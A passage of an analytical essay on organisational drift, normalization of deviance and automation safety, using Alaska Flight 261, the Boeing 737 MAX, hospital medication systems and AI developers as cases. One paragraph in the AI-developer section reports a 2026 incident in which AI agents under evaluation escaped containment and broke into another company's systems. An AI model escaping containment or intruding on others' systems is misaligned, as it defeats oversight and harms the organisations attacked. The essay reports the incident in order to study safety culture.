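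A comparison with other airlines is more useful. Three weeks after the crash, before investigators had linked it to lubrication, The Seattle Times reported that many airlines lubricated their jackscrews more often than Alaska Airlines did (*Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska*, 2000). This suggests that Alaska was unusual, but it is only one comparison, involving one part, and the newspaper made it because of the crash.

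### Whether any evidence could count against drift

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, complain that Charles Perrow's theory that some systems are bound to have accidents fits every possible outcome and so explains very little. A long record without such an accident doesn't refute the theory, since one could still happen tomorrow. An analyst can also decide whether an accident counts as "normal" by choosing where to draw the boundary of the system.

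The idea of drift is similarly hard to disprove. If an organisation relaxes its rules and nothing happens, a proponent can say it has not failed yet. If it tightens them, the proponent can say some counter-pressure stopped the drift. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) goes further and calls the idea mystifying, partly for disregarding engineering design principles.

Silvast and Kelman argue that Perrow's theory is still worth teaching, because even a truism is useful when society behaves as if it were false. The same argument justifies using drift as a general warning. But such a warning doesn't help a regulator who has time to inspect only five of 50 airlines decide which five to inspect.

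Dekker does make one claim that evidence could contradict, which is that accidents in very safe industries, such as Western commercial aviation, follow normal work rather than reported incidents. Alaska Airlines mechanics often greased the jackscrew outdoors at night, from the basket of a lift truck, through panels that barely had room for one hand. They had no reason to report this, because it was how they normally did the job. Dekker would be wrong if airlines usually received a growing number of incident reports about a part before it caused a crash. Challenger looks like a counterexample, since NASA's engineers had documented O-ring damage for years, but Dekker could reply that the shuttle was never a very safe system.

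### Whether drift excuses bad decisions

Dekker writes of the longer intervals between wear checks that "no rules were violated, no laws broken." This may be right about the intervals, which the FAA had accepted, but the NTSB's investigation found problems elsewhere in the airline's maintenance. The airline had made its own tool for the wear check, and it did not meet the specifications of Boeing, by then the manufacturer. The NTSB could not determine whether the tool had distorted the 1997 reading. After the crash, the airline made 11 more of these tools, even though Boeing had asked operators to make sure their tools matched its drawing. The manager of tool control, who helped make the 11 tools, told investigators that they were not even close to matching it.

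The NTSB also concluded that FAA surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years, according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002). The NTSB named insufficient greasing as the probable cause and listed the longer intervals and the FAA's approval of them as contributing factors.

Dekker treats the home-made tool as one more thing that nobody would have reported, because mechanics used it every time. That may explain why it stayed in use, but the tool was still noncompliant, and a manager who knew the specification could have replaced it at any time.

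The best reply to this objection is that explaining a decision is different from excusing it. If an airline dismisses a manager but keeps the same budget and schedule, the next manager will face the same pressures and may well make the same choices. Rasmussen makes a stronger claim, that removing one "root cause" would very likely only have delayed the accident until another cause triggered it. This seems too strong for Flight 261. A second jackscrew, or some other backup that could hold the tail, might have saved the aircraft even if someone forgot the grease. The NTSB urged the FAA to look for ways to remove such catastrophic flaws and to require fail-safe mechanisms where practical. Flight 261 therefore involved both drift and particular decisions that people could have made differently, including a design decision from the 1960s.

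### Evidence from before an accident

A fair test of drift would begin before anyone knew which organisations would fail. Researchers would choose a safety margin to measure, write down the original standard, and follow many organisations, including some that had tightened their rules. In 1996, for example, they could have listed the greasing interval at every airline that flew the MD-80 family and predicted that jackscrews would wear fastest where the intervals were longest. Crashes are too rare to test such a prediction, but jackscrews wear on every aircraft. If the longest intervals had produced no extra wear, this would have shown that the airlines had saved money without losing any margin.

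Changes in judgement need a different test. Before each flight, engineers could write down how much O-ring damage would make them stop launching. If that limit rose every time the damage did, with no new analysis to justify it, that would be good evidence of normalization, even if every flight landed safely. If the limit stayed the same, or rose only after tests showed that the seals could tolerate more damage, Vaughan's account would be a poor explanation.

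Rae and colleagues want researchers to do more of this sort of work, observing what people do on ordinary days before recommending changes. They complain that safety science has produced plenty of theories and case studies but few good tests of whether any method makes organisations safer. This criticism applies to most of the field, so it counts no more against drift than against many rival theories.

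### Whether AI developers are drifting

Barkett and colleagues apply these ideas to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. From Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, they take four mechanisms that they think also operate at AI developers:

- **Production pressure.** Companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous.
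- **False assurance from past success.** When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, developers treat this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety staff, product staff and senior managers work in separate teams, so a warning may never reach the person who decides on a release.
- **Weak independent oversight.** Developers write their own safety policies, run many of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

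Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, but they often can't tell whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. AI developers also think about these risks much more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and many employ large safety teams. Barkett and colleagues respond that awareness is not enough while the pressures and reporting lines stay the same, though they admit that this is hard to verify. Several safety researchers have left AI companies and complained publicly about falling standards. Their departures are consistent with the theory, but could also occur at a company that is learning under difficult conditions.

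Normalization of deviance also requires a norm to deviate from. The shuttle's designers had intended the joints never to fail, so any O-ring damage departed from the design. AI development has few settled standards, and Barkett and colleagues say that industry practice becomes the baseline instead. That makes drift harder to detect and harder to prove. The benefits office has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it never wrote down how many experienced caseworkers it needed.

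Barkett and colleagues also point to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Safeguards clearly failed, but it is less clear that OpenAI had grown used to weak ones. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of that year's incidents at three organisations, concludes that normalization remains a hypothesis. One episode per organisation can't show that people repeatedly accepted the same departure from standards, and the public record of decisions is too short to test the idea.

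Barkett and colleagues propose a test that uses the safety policies AI companies publish and revise. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety. If it is normalizing deviance, the revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the wording should become more permissive over time. Anyone can check these predictions against the published versions.

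The two explanations may be hard to separate, because a rival's release can also provide information about safety. Suppose a company requires a month of testing before each release, and a rival then releases a similar model after one week without any disaster. If the company cuts its own testing to a week, it can say the rival's release showed that the extra three weeks were unnecessary. NASA's managers drew a similar conclusion from 24 safe flights. To tell whether the company had better grounds than they did, a researcher would need to know what those weeks of testing had caught in the past.

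## The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people aboard. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Barkett and colleagues use the crashes as an example of normalized deviance. US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government over some of the same events.

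Two investigations reconstructed how Boeing developed the software. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which focuses on certification. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which is much harsher about Boeing but draws on internal emails and interviews with the people who ran the programme.

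### The first version

In 2011, Airbus had a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the existing one. The 737 sits low, so engineers had to mount the engines higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose pitched up. In a tight, high-speed turn required for certification, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but the rules required its resistance to change smoothly. Engineers first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so they chose to fix it with software.

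MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The first version could tilt it by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only at high speed, and only when both the G-force and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) were high. Airline passengers almost never experience such conditions.

Boeing tested an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012. One test pilot dealt with it in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked two test pilots whether to classify the failure as "hazardous", if trained pilots would respond quickly enough, or "catastrophic", if some would not. Boeing settled on hazardous and justified this in internal documents partly by citing "pilot training to recognize the runaway".

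### One sensor

Each 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on either side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing had built MCAS into an older function called speed trim, which ran on a single channel and did not compare sensors. Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate a wrong activation of MCAS as serious enough to require a second sensor.

The calculation behind that assessment was generous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in less usual conditions at the time, so the equipment itself had to meet a standard of only one in ten thousand. Both crashes, however, began during ordinary climbs after take-off.

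Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on a military tanker. It took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots switch it off by pulling back on the stick. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the 737 MAX version was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, according to the House committee, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

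The certification rules also gave nobody a strong reason to examine the sensors. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, the rules focus mainly on the parts that have changed and the parts those changes affect. The sensors were in neither group, because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, even though MCAS depended heavily on them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the process.

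Boeing had also analysed what would happen if one sensor failed completely while the other gave a false reading. That combination was already catastrophic before MCAS existed, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added the software. It treated this worst case as covering the milder ones, and missed that a single false reading had become far more dangerous.

### The redesign of March 2016

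In early 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Engineers extended MCAS to cover low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could tilt the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A slow approach to a stall involves normal G-force, so high G-force could no longer serve as a second condition for activation. A false reading from one sensor could now activate MCAS in ordinary flight.

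Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief engineer, approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Teal later told the House committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

Boeing analysed the safety of Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds, and did not redo the analysis when Revision D added low speeds. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no documented safety analysis of any revision after C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case, presumably because a given tilt of the stabiliser has more effect on a fast aircraft. But this reasoning did not account for how far the stabiliser would move if the pilots were slow to react.

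Boeing assumed that pilots would take four seconds to respond, one to notice the problem and three to act. These figures came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming, and the three-second figure dates back to at least 1968. The review found no study that supported these figures. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

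MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the effect of a slow response to one activation is easy to calculate:

| Limit on movement | Time to reach the limit | Tilt after 4 seconds | Tilt after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6° (first version) | 2.2 seconds | 0.6° | 0.6° |
| 2.5° (after the redesign) | 9.3 seconds | 1.1° | 2.5° |

With the lower limit, a pilot who took ten seconds to react faced the same tilt as one who took four, because the software stopped before either of them acted. Once Boeing raised the limit, the slower pilot faced more than twice as much tilt as the faster one. Boeing kept the same assumption about reaction times, although an error in it would now have much more serious effects.

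### Pilots as the safeguard

The table covers a single activation, but MCAS could activate again after a pilot corrected it. In June 2016, a test pilot reported that the software kept undoing his adjustments. One engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that the pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Another engineer wrongly wrote that MCAS would shut down if its sensor data were faulty.

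Participants at a meeting on 22 June decided that the software did not need to be redesigned to handle a false sensor reading. Boeing considered repeated MCAS activations no worse than one, since it expected pilots to reset the stabiliser each time. It recorded this reasoning in an email but not in the formal certification documents. According to the House committee, Indonesian investigators later tested repeated activations in a simulator and found that after two without a correction, the control column became too heavy to move. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

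The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to MCAS when a false angle-of-attack reading was also shaking the control column and setting off warnings about airspeed and altitude. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped, but it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet because the software tied it to an optional display.

Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor, and could then move the stabiliser back with a hand wheel. The wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up and the stabiliser moves further out of position. The Joint Authorities Technical Review tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that its wheel had no such resistance. Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew of Flight 302 cut the power and then found that the hand wheel was not working.

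### Missing from the manual

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the 737 MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. In 2013, a group of its employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name, sometimes calling it new. The committee accepts that Boeing provided information but argues that it did so in a way that played down the software's importance.

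On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed the FAA. He asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual because it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". This was a fair description of the first version. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later said that the company had not wanted to give pilots more information than was useful.

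The FAA's training specialists therefore never assessed what pilots needed to know about the version that went into service.

### Who knew what

The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do some certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did this. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliners. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. It had originally kept approval of two safety documents that covered MCAS, but it delegated those too, in December 2016 and January 2017. It certified the aircraft in March 2017. Congress has since changed the law on certification.

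FAA engineers would not have learned enough from reading the documents anyway. Many were revised from paperwork for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, while the detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. Six of those, written between 2015 and 2018, mentioned the ten-second reaction. At least four employees who acted for the FAA had prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of them. No specific rule required these employees to tell the agency, and the House committee found no sign that anyone did.

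Knowledge was also divided within the FAA. Boeing says it told the agency many times that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the expanded software during test flights, but the official who dealt with the manual still didn't know. Inside Boeing, each team assessed the safety of the system it was designing, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not identify an independent group that combined the assessments. Boeing relied heavily on test pilots to judge how the parts would work together. The review found no assessment of MCAS as a complete function. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which standards a modified aircraft must meet.

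### The criminal case

In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, including the group that decides how much training pilots need. Prosecutors agreed to suspend the case in a settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines.

According to prosecutors, Forkner learned during a simulator session in November 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speeds, but did not tell the FAA. Two months later, he asked the agency to remove MCAS from a list of differences between the old and new aircraft. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

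In 2024, the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the terms of the settlement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then agreed to drop the case in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, so Boeing was not convicted, although it had made an admission in the case.

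### Drift or a design fault

The deception explains why the FAA's training specialists were badly informed, but not why Boeing used a single sensor, which it had chosen before Forkner's email. If Forkner had told the FAA everything, the agency might have insisted on simulator training and an entry in the manual, but one false reading from that sensor could still have pushed the nose down.

It is hard to know whether better-informed pilots would have survived. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them how to cut the power, and they landed safely. The captain left this step out of the maintenance log, so the next crew never heard of it. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, the FAA had ordered airlines to add the procedure to their flight manuals, and Boeing had sent them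 a description of MCAS. This information probably helped, but it did not make the aircraft safe.

Relying on a single sensor was an identifiable mistake. Boeing's design instructions prioritized removing a hazard over relying on pilots to handle it, an engineer had raised the problem, and the tanker showed that the company knew how to do better. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors. In a preliminary review dated August 2020, before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

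Drift better explains why so few people saw the mistake as serious. In the first version, the lower limit and the G-force condition made a bad sensor much less dangerous. The redesign removed both protections, but the change was approved as an update to software that Boeing had already analysed. The new limit was four times the old one, a large change, and anyone who compared the two figures could have asked for a new analysis. The procedures made it easy to skip that analysis, but Boeing was still responsible for skipping it.

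Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance fits the FAA better than it fits the software. NASA's managers grew used to damaged O-rings over years of safe flights, but MCAS had no such history, because it reached its final form before the 737 MAX had carried any passengers. Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of mostly successful work with Boeing had led the FAA to trust the company when it should have checked. The three-second reaction time probably remained in use for a similar reason, since few accidents had given anyone cause to doubt it.

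Barkett and colleagues also write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks", which is too simple. Different people knew about the sensor, the slow test pilot and the larger movement, and at least one engineer was mistaken about what the software would do. Still, some of them asked the right questions, so the crashes were more foreseeable than Perrow's theory of normal accidents would imply.

### Lessons for organisations that adopt AI

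An organisation can easily give an AI system more authority than it had during testing. The benefits office might approve a drafting tool because a caseworker reads every letter. A year later, it might let the tool send letters about sums under £50 by itself, and then raise the limit to £500. The original test would still be on file, and the tool might be as accurate as before. But the test measured how often the tool made mistakes when a person was there to catch them, not how much harm those mistakes would do without one. The office should repeat its assessment whenever it raises the limit, and include the tool's input data even if that data hasn't changed.

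Organisations also tend to assume that a person will step in. A caseworker who reviews 200 drafts in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. To test whether that is enough, the office could plant errors among the drafts on a busy day without warning the caseworker. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended similar tests for aircraft, to see what happens when pilots don't respond as the designers expect.

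The comparison is limited because the 737 MAX was one product from one manufacturer. Boeing had nearly all the relevant documents and could correct the main fault by changing its own software. The FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft, and regulators around the world grounded it within days of the second crash. By contrast, an office that buys four AI tools may have four suppliers, none of which knows how the office uses the other three tools, and there may be no regulator that has to approve the combination.

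The crashes are also poor evidence about gradual dependence. MCAS did not take over a job that pilots had once done by hand, so they had no skill to lose. The first crash came only 17 months after the aircraft entered service, and the fault was there from the start.

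## Hospital automation

Many hospital machines, unlike the 737 MAX's software, took over jobs that people used to do by hand. Doctors once wrote drug orders on paper, technicians counted out the tablets, and nurses compared them with a chart. Hospitals automated these jobs mainly to prevent mistakes, and often succeeded. But in 2013, a well-equipped hospital gave a teenager 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one, after the order passed through several systems meant to make medication safer.

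### How one tablet became 38½

The patient, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease, was at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved for his book *The Digital Doctor* and retold the story in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

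The order screen accepted doses in milligrams or milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A doctor first ordered the drug by weight, and a pharmacist asked her to change the dose to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, but the screen kept the unit from the earlier order and recorded 160 mg per kilogram. The boy weighed about 38.5 kg, so the order came to about 6,160 mg, or 38½ tablets.

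The software warned the doctor about the dose, and she dismissed the warning. It then warned the pharmacist, who shared a cramped room with three colleagues and got alerts about almost every drug. The pharmacist also dismissed the warning and approved the order.

The order then went to a robot, which Wachter says cost $7 million. UCSF had opened its robotic pharmacy two years earlier to improve patient safety (UCSF, 2011). Its machines pick and package individual doses and put them on a bar-coded plastic ring that holds 12 hours' worth of a patient's drugs. The robot packed all of the tablets, but Wachter thinks a technician pouring them from a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on.

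The nurse that evening was covering an unfamiliar ward. She thought the order was odd, but she knew a doctor and a pharmacist had approved it, and she didn't want to look foolish. She also expected the bar-code scanner to alert her if the dose was wrong. When she scanned the first tablet, the system prompted her for 38 more. She later told Wachter she had thought the boy was a good kid for taking them all, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016).

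*Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (The Hospitalist, 2016) reports that the boy became anxious and slightly confused, and complained of tingling and numbness all over. Hours after taking the tablets, he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

### What each check compared

None of the equipment broke. The order screen kept the last unit because the hospital had configured it to, the warnings appeared, and the robot packed what the order listed. The scanner, as designed, confirmed that the nurse's tablets matched the order.

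The scan only compared the tablets with the order, but the nurse treated it as a fresh check on the dose. It would have passed any dose that the doctor and pharmacist had approved, so it should not have made her more confident that this one was right. The robot had no information about a sensible dose either. Only the software's warnings compared the order with a normal dose, and two people had already dismissed those. After that, the patient's safety depended on somebody trusting their own sense that 38½ tablets was absurd.

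One could blame the overdose on a badly designed screen and two careless clicks. The hospital could probably have prevented it by making doctors choose the unit every time, or by having the software refuse any order above, say, ten times the usual dose. Wachter finds the first slip less interesting than what followed, because people will always make such slips and there were five or six chances to catch this one. UCSF fired nobody, but Wachter doesn't think that blaming "the system" excuses everyone. He gives the example of hospitals where half the staff don't clean their hands even though there is a gel dispenser every three feet.

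### Too many warnings

Dismissing a warning about a 39-fold overdose seems less strange given how many other warnings hospital staff receive. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*, a page on a US government patient-safety website, cites a study of intensive-care units where monitors produced 187 warnings per patient per day. In another study, clinicians in veterans' primary care received more than 100 alerts a day.

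Suppose two of a clinician's 100 daily alerts matter. Spending 30 seconds on each would take 50 minutes. A clinician who dismisses them all unread saves most of that time and is right 98 times out of 100, but misses both alerts that matter.

Each alert may have been reasonable to add. A hospital might test a new warning about kidney disease, find that it catches one serious error a month, and switch it on. But the test wouldn't measure how much less closely doctors then read the existing warnings. If they miss two other errors a month as a result, the new alert does more harm than good, even though it works as designed.

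Most dismissals of alerts are sensible, which makes the dangerous ones harder to find. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (AHRQ PSNet, 2019) describes a study by Nanji and colleagues of nearly 340,000 alerts that hospital staff overrode in three years. Nearly all overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug warnings were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's age or kidneys were not. This suggests that hospitals could cut many allergy and duplicate-drug alerts and make the age and kidney alerts harder to dismiss. But the figures cover only overridden alerts, so they don't show how often an allergy warning changed a doctor's mind.

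A study of intensive care, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, found that most alert overrides were appropriate and harmless. It identified seven cases in which a drug harmed a patient, and harm was more likely when staff had wrongly overridden an alert. Seven cases are too few to measure the risk precisely.

### The dispute over computerised ordering

Wachter chose the overdose because it was dramatic, so that one case can't show whether electronic ordering makes hospitals safer overall. Researchers had debated this question since at least 2005, when two studies challenged the common view that computers would solve the problem of medication errors.

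*Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005), by Ross Koppel and colleagues, identified 22 situations in which ordering software made medication errors more likely, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary (2011). Earlier studies had found that computerised ordering cut medication errors by up to 81%, but few researchers had looked for errors it might contribute to. Koppel's team interviewed, surveyed and shadowed staff at a large teaching hospital. A doctor there might need to look through 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs, which made it easier to select the wrong one, Relias Media's *CPOE leads to other errors if implemented improperly* reports. Busy nurses also recorded doses late, so the next doctor might see an out-of-date record.

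Critics replied that the researchers had studied only one hospital, and that the software dated from the late 1960s and was no longer used there, according to American Medical News (2005). Both points limit how far the findings apply to newer systems. The researchers looked for ways the software could cause errors, so their study can't show whether the hospital made more errors with it than it would have on paper.

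The second study examined deaths at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which had installed a commercial ordering system in just six days. Han and colleagues compared the 13 months before the installation with the five months after it, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation* (2011). Among children transferred from other hospitals, the death rate rose from 2.8% (39 of 1,394) to 6.57% (36 of 548). At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died.

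The rise is too large for chance to be a likely explanation, but the software may not have caused all of it. Five months can't cover every season, and the hospital may have changed in other ways. Han and colleagues suggested delay as a plausible explanation. Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) reports that giving drugs through the new system took longer. Doctors also had to wait until a sick child had arrived and been registered before ordering drugs, which they could previously do while the child was still on the way.

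By contrast, Del Beccaro and colleagues found no change in intensive-care deaths at a children's hospital in Seattle in the 13 months after it introduced computerised ordering, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation*. Standard sets of orders made entry quicker, and staff could still get drugs outside the system in an emergency. The hospital also stressed that doctors and nurses should keep talking face to face. Del Beccaro and colleagues credited the result to lessons from earlier installation problems. In 2010, Longhurst and colleagues reported that deaths fell by 20% at a children's hospital at Stanford after it installed a commercial system, though the confidence interval ran from about 1% to 40%.

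None of these hospitals randomly assigned patients to computerised or paper ordering, so the studies can't isolate the effect of the software. Still, they suggest that computerised ordering is not inherently safe or dangerous. The most useful difference between Pittsburgh and Seattle is that Seattle deliberately kept a quick way to treat a child when the normal process was too slow.

Pittsburgh is also a poor example of slow drift, since the hospital changed how it worked in under a week. Wachter blames haste for some of the wider trouble with hospital computers. Most industries take 10 or 20 years to go digital, which gives them time to find and fix problems, but American hospitals moved much faster because of about $30 billion in federal money. An organisation can therefore lose its margin for error by changing quickly as well as slowly.

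### Errors on paper

Handwritten orders also harm people. Doctors write illegibly, misplace decimal points and forget allergies, and a tired technician can count out the wrong drug. Wachter thinks computers have "unambiguously" made care safer overall, even though they can do "breathtaking harm".

A system can prevent most drug errors and still introduce dangerous new ones. Suppose a hospital makes 100 serious drug errors a year on paper. It buys a system that prevents 81 of them and introduces five new ones, leaving 24. These numbers are invented, except for the 81% reduction, which is the best result that Koppel's team cited. With these numbers, going back to paper would be a mistake. But if one of the five new errors is a 39-fold overdose, it may do more harm than dozens of the old errors combined, and a hospital that only counts errors would miss this.

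Judging a system by the number of errors can also make it look better for patients than it is. AHRQ PSNet summarises a study of computerised ordering for children in hospital. Fewer serious errors got past staff and reached patients, but the total number of injuries from drugs did not fall. The rate of dosing errors, the most common drug errors in children, did not fall either, although the software had features designed to prevent them.

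### When the machines stop

A *fallback* is the people, skills, tools and procedures that would take over if an automated system failed. In *Automation, Interaction, Complexity, and Failure*, Wears and Cook describe an emergency department that found out how good its fallback was when a patient was already struggling to breathe.

The hospital kept nearly all its drugs in 40 computer-controlled cabinets, which it had begun using in 1994 to track stock and reduce errors and theft. On the wards, a cabinet released a drug only if it could find a pharmacist-approved order in the hospital's main computer system. The emergency department's cabinets skipped this check because staff there often couldn't wait.

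About two weeks before the incident, the main system failed during an upgrade. Pharmacy operators turned off the order check so that ward nurses could still get drugs. They turned the check back on when the system recovered, but the system crashed again, and they began turning the check off again. To do this, the pharmacy's computer had to exchange messages with the cabinets about every item they held. This time the messages flooded the cabinets, and many stopped responding, including one in the emergency department's resuscitation area that had never used the check.

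The nurse found the drug cabinet frozen six minutes after staff had recognised that the patient was in severe distress. Colleagues tried other cabinets and searched anywhere drugs might have been left. After 15 minutes, they found albuterol, which opens the airways, in another treatment area. A pharmacist could have forced the cabinet open, but its drawers had no labels, so he arranged for runners to bring drugs from the main pharmacy one floor below. By 30 minutes, the patient had everything the doctors had ordered. She left hospital eight days later with no lasting harm.

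The hospital had bought the cabinets without formally assessing the risks. Its planners had assumed that the "crash cart", a trolley of emergency drugs, would be enough if the cabinets broke down. But the cart held drugs for patients whose hearts had stopped, and this patient needed drugs to prevent that. Nurses and emergency doctors had objected on safety grounds, but they weren't on the planning team, and others dismissed them as obstructive. The hospital was in a severe financial crisis, and its leaders were eager for the savings.

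Afterwards, some people at the hospital took the incident as proof that the system was safe, since staff had coped and nobody was harmed. Nurses concluded the opposite and started hoarding drugs. The fallback did work, but partly because some drugs happened to be outside the cabinets and the pharmacy was only a flight of stairs away. A hospital with tidier stock control, or with its pharmacy in another building, would have had a worse fallback, and its daily figures would not have shown this.

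A much larger failure came on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Researchers estimated that it disrupted digital services at at least 759 US hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. They checked at regular intervals whether hospitals' internet-connected systems responded. More than a fifth of the outages they saw involved services that patients use directly or that staff use to treat them. These checks can detect that a service has stopped, but not whether staff managed without it or whether any patient suffered. The outage was a common-cause failure, in which one shared weakness disables many systems together, so a hospital that had planned to rely on its neighbour might have found that the neighbour was affected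 too.

Staff at Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Boston, had to record patients' details on paper during the CrowdStrike outage. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* reports that the health system's executives described updating the procedures for such periods as a big part of being prepared. Hospitals can also rehearse by planning an outage. This amounts to a removal test if the hospital counts how much work staff complete and runs some of the drills at busy times, since a drill at a quiet time would mostly test whether staff can find the paper forms.

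### Several AI tools in one clinic

Hospitals are adding AI tools that write notes from recorded conversations, rank patients by urgency and warn staff about possible mistakes. Researchers still mostly test these tools one at a time. For example, the 2025 and 2026 studies of whether endoscopists lose skill each covered a single kind of software. In a 2025 trial in Los Angeles, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors to one of two note-writing tools or to neither. The trial shows how each tool performs, but not how it affects other software that reads the notes.

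Trials of this sort can still find real benefits. In 2025, Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi and found that clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors when an AI tool reviewed their decisions and flagged possible mistakes. A clinic would have good reason to want such a tool, but less evidence about what happens when the tool relies on notes that another AI system wrote.

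Suppose a patient mentions "new chest pain" and the note-writing tool records "no chest pain". A triage tool reads the note and puts her near the back of the queue, and a third tool reads it and gives no warning. A doctor might take the low ranking and the lack of a warning as two signs that the note is right, although both were based on it. The nurse at UCSF made the same mistake with the bar-code scan.

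To find out whether two tools work well together, researchers need four groups of clinics. The results below are invented.

| Tools in use | Urgent cases missed per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Note-writing only | 9 |
| Triage only | 7 |
| Both | 11 |

In separate trials, the note-writing tool would prevent one missed case per 1,000 patients and the triage tool would prevent three. A clinic that added these benefits would expect missed cases to fall from 10 per 1,000 patients to six with both tools, but they would rise to 11.

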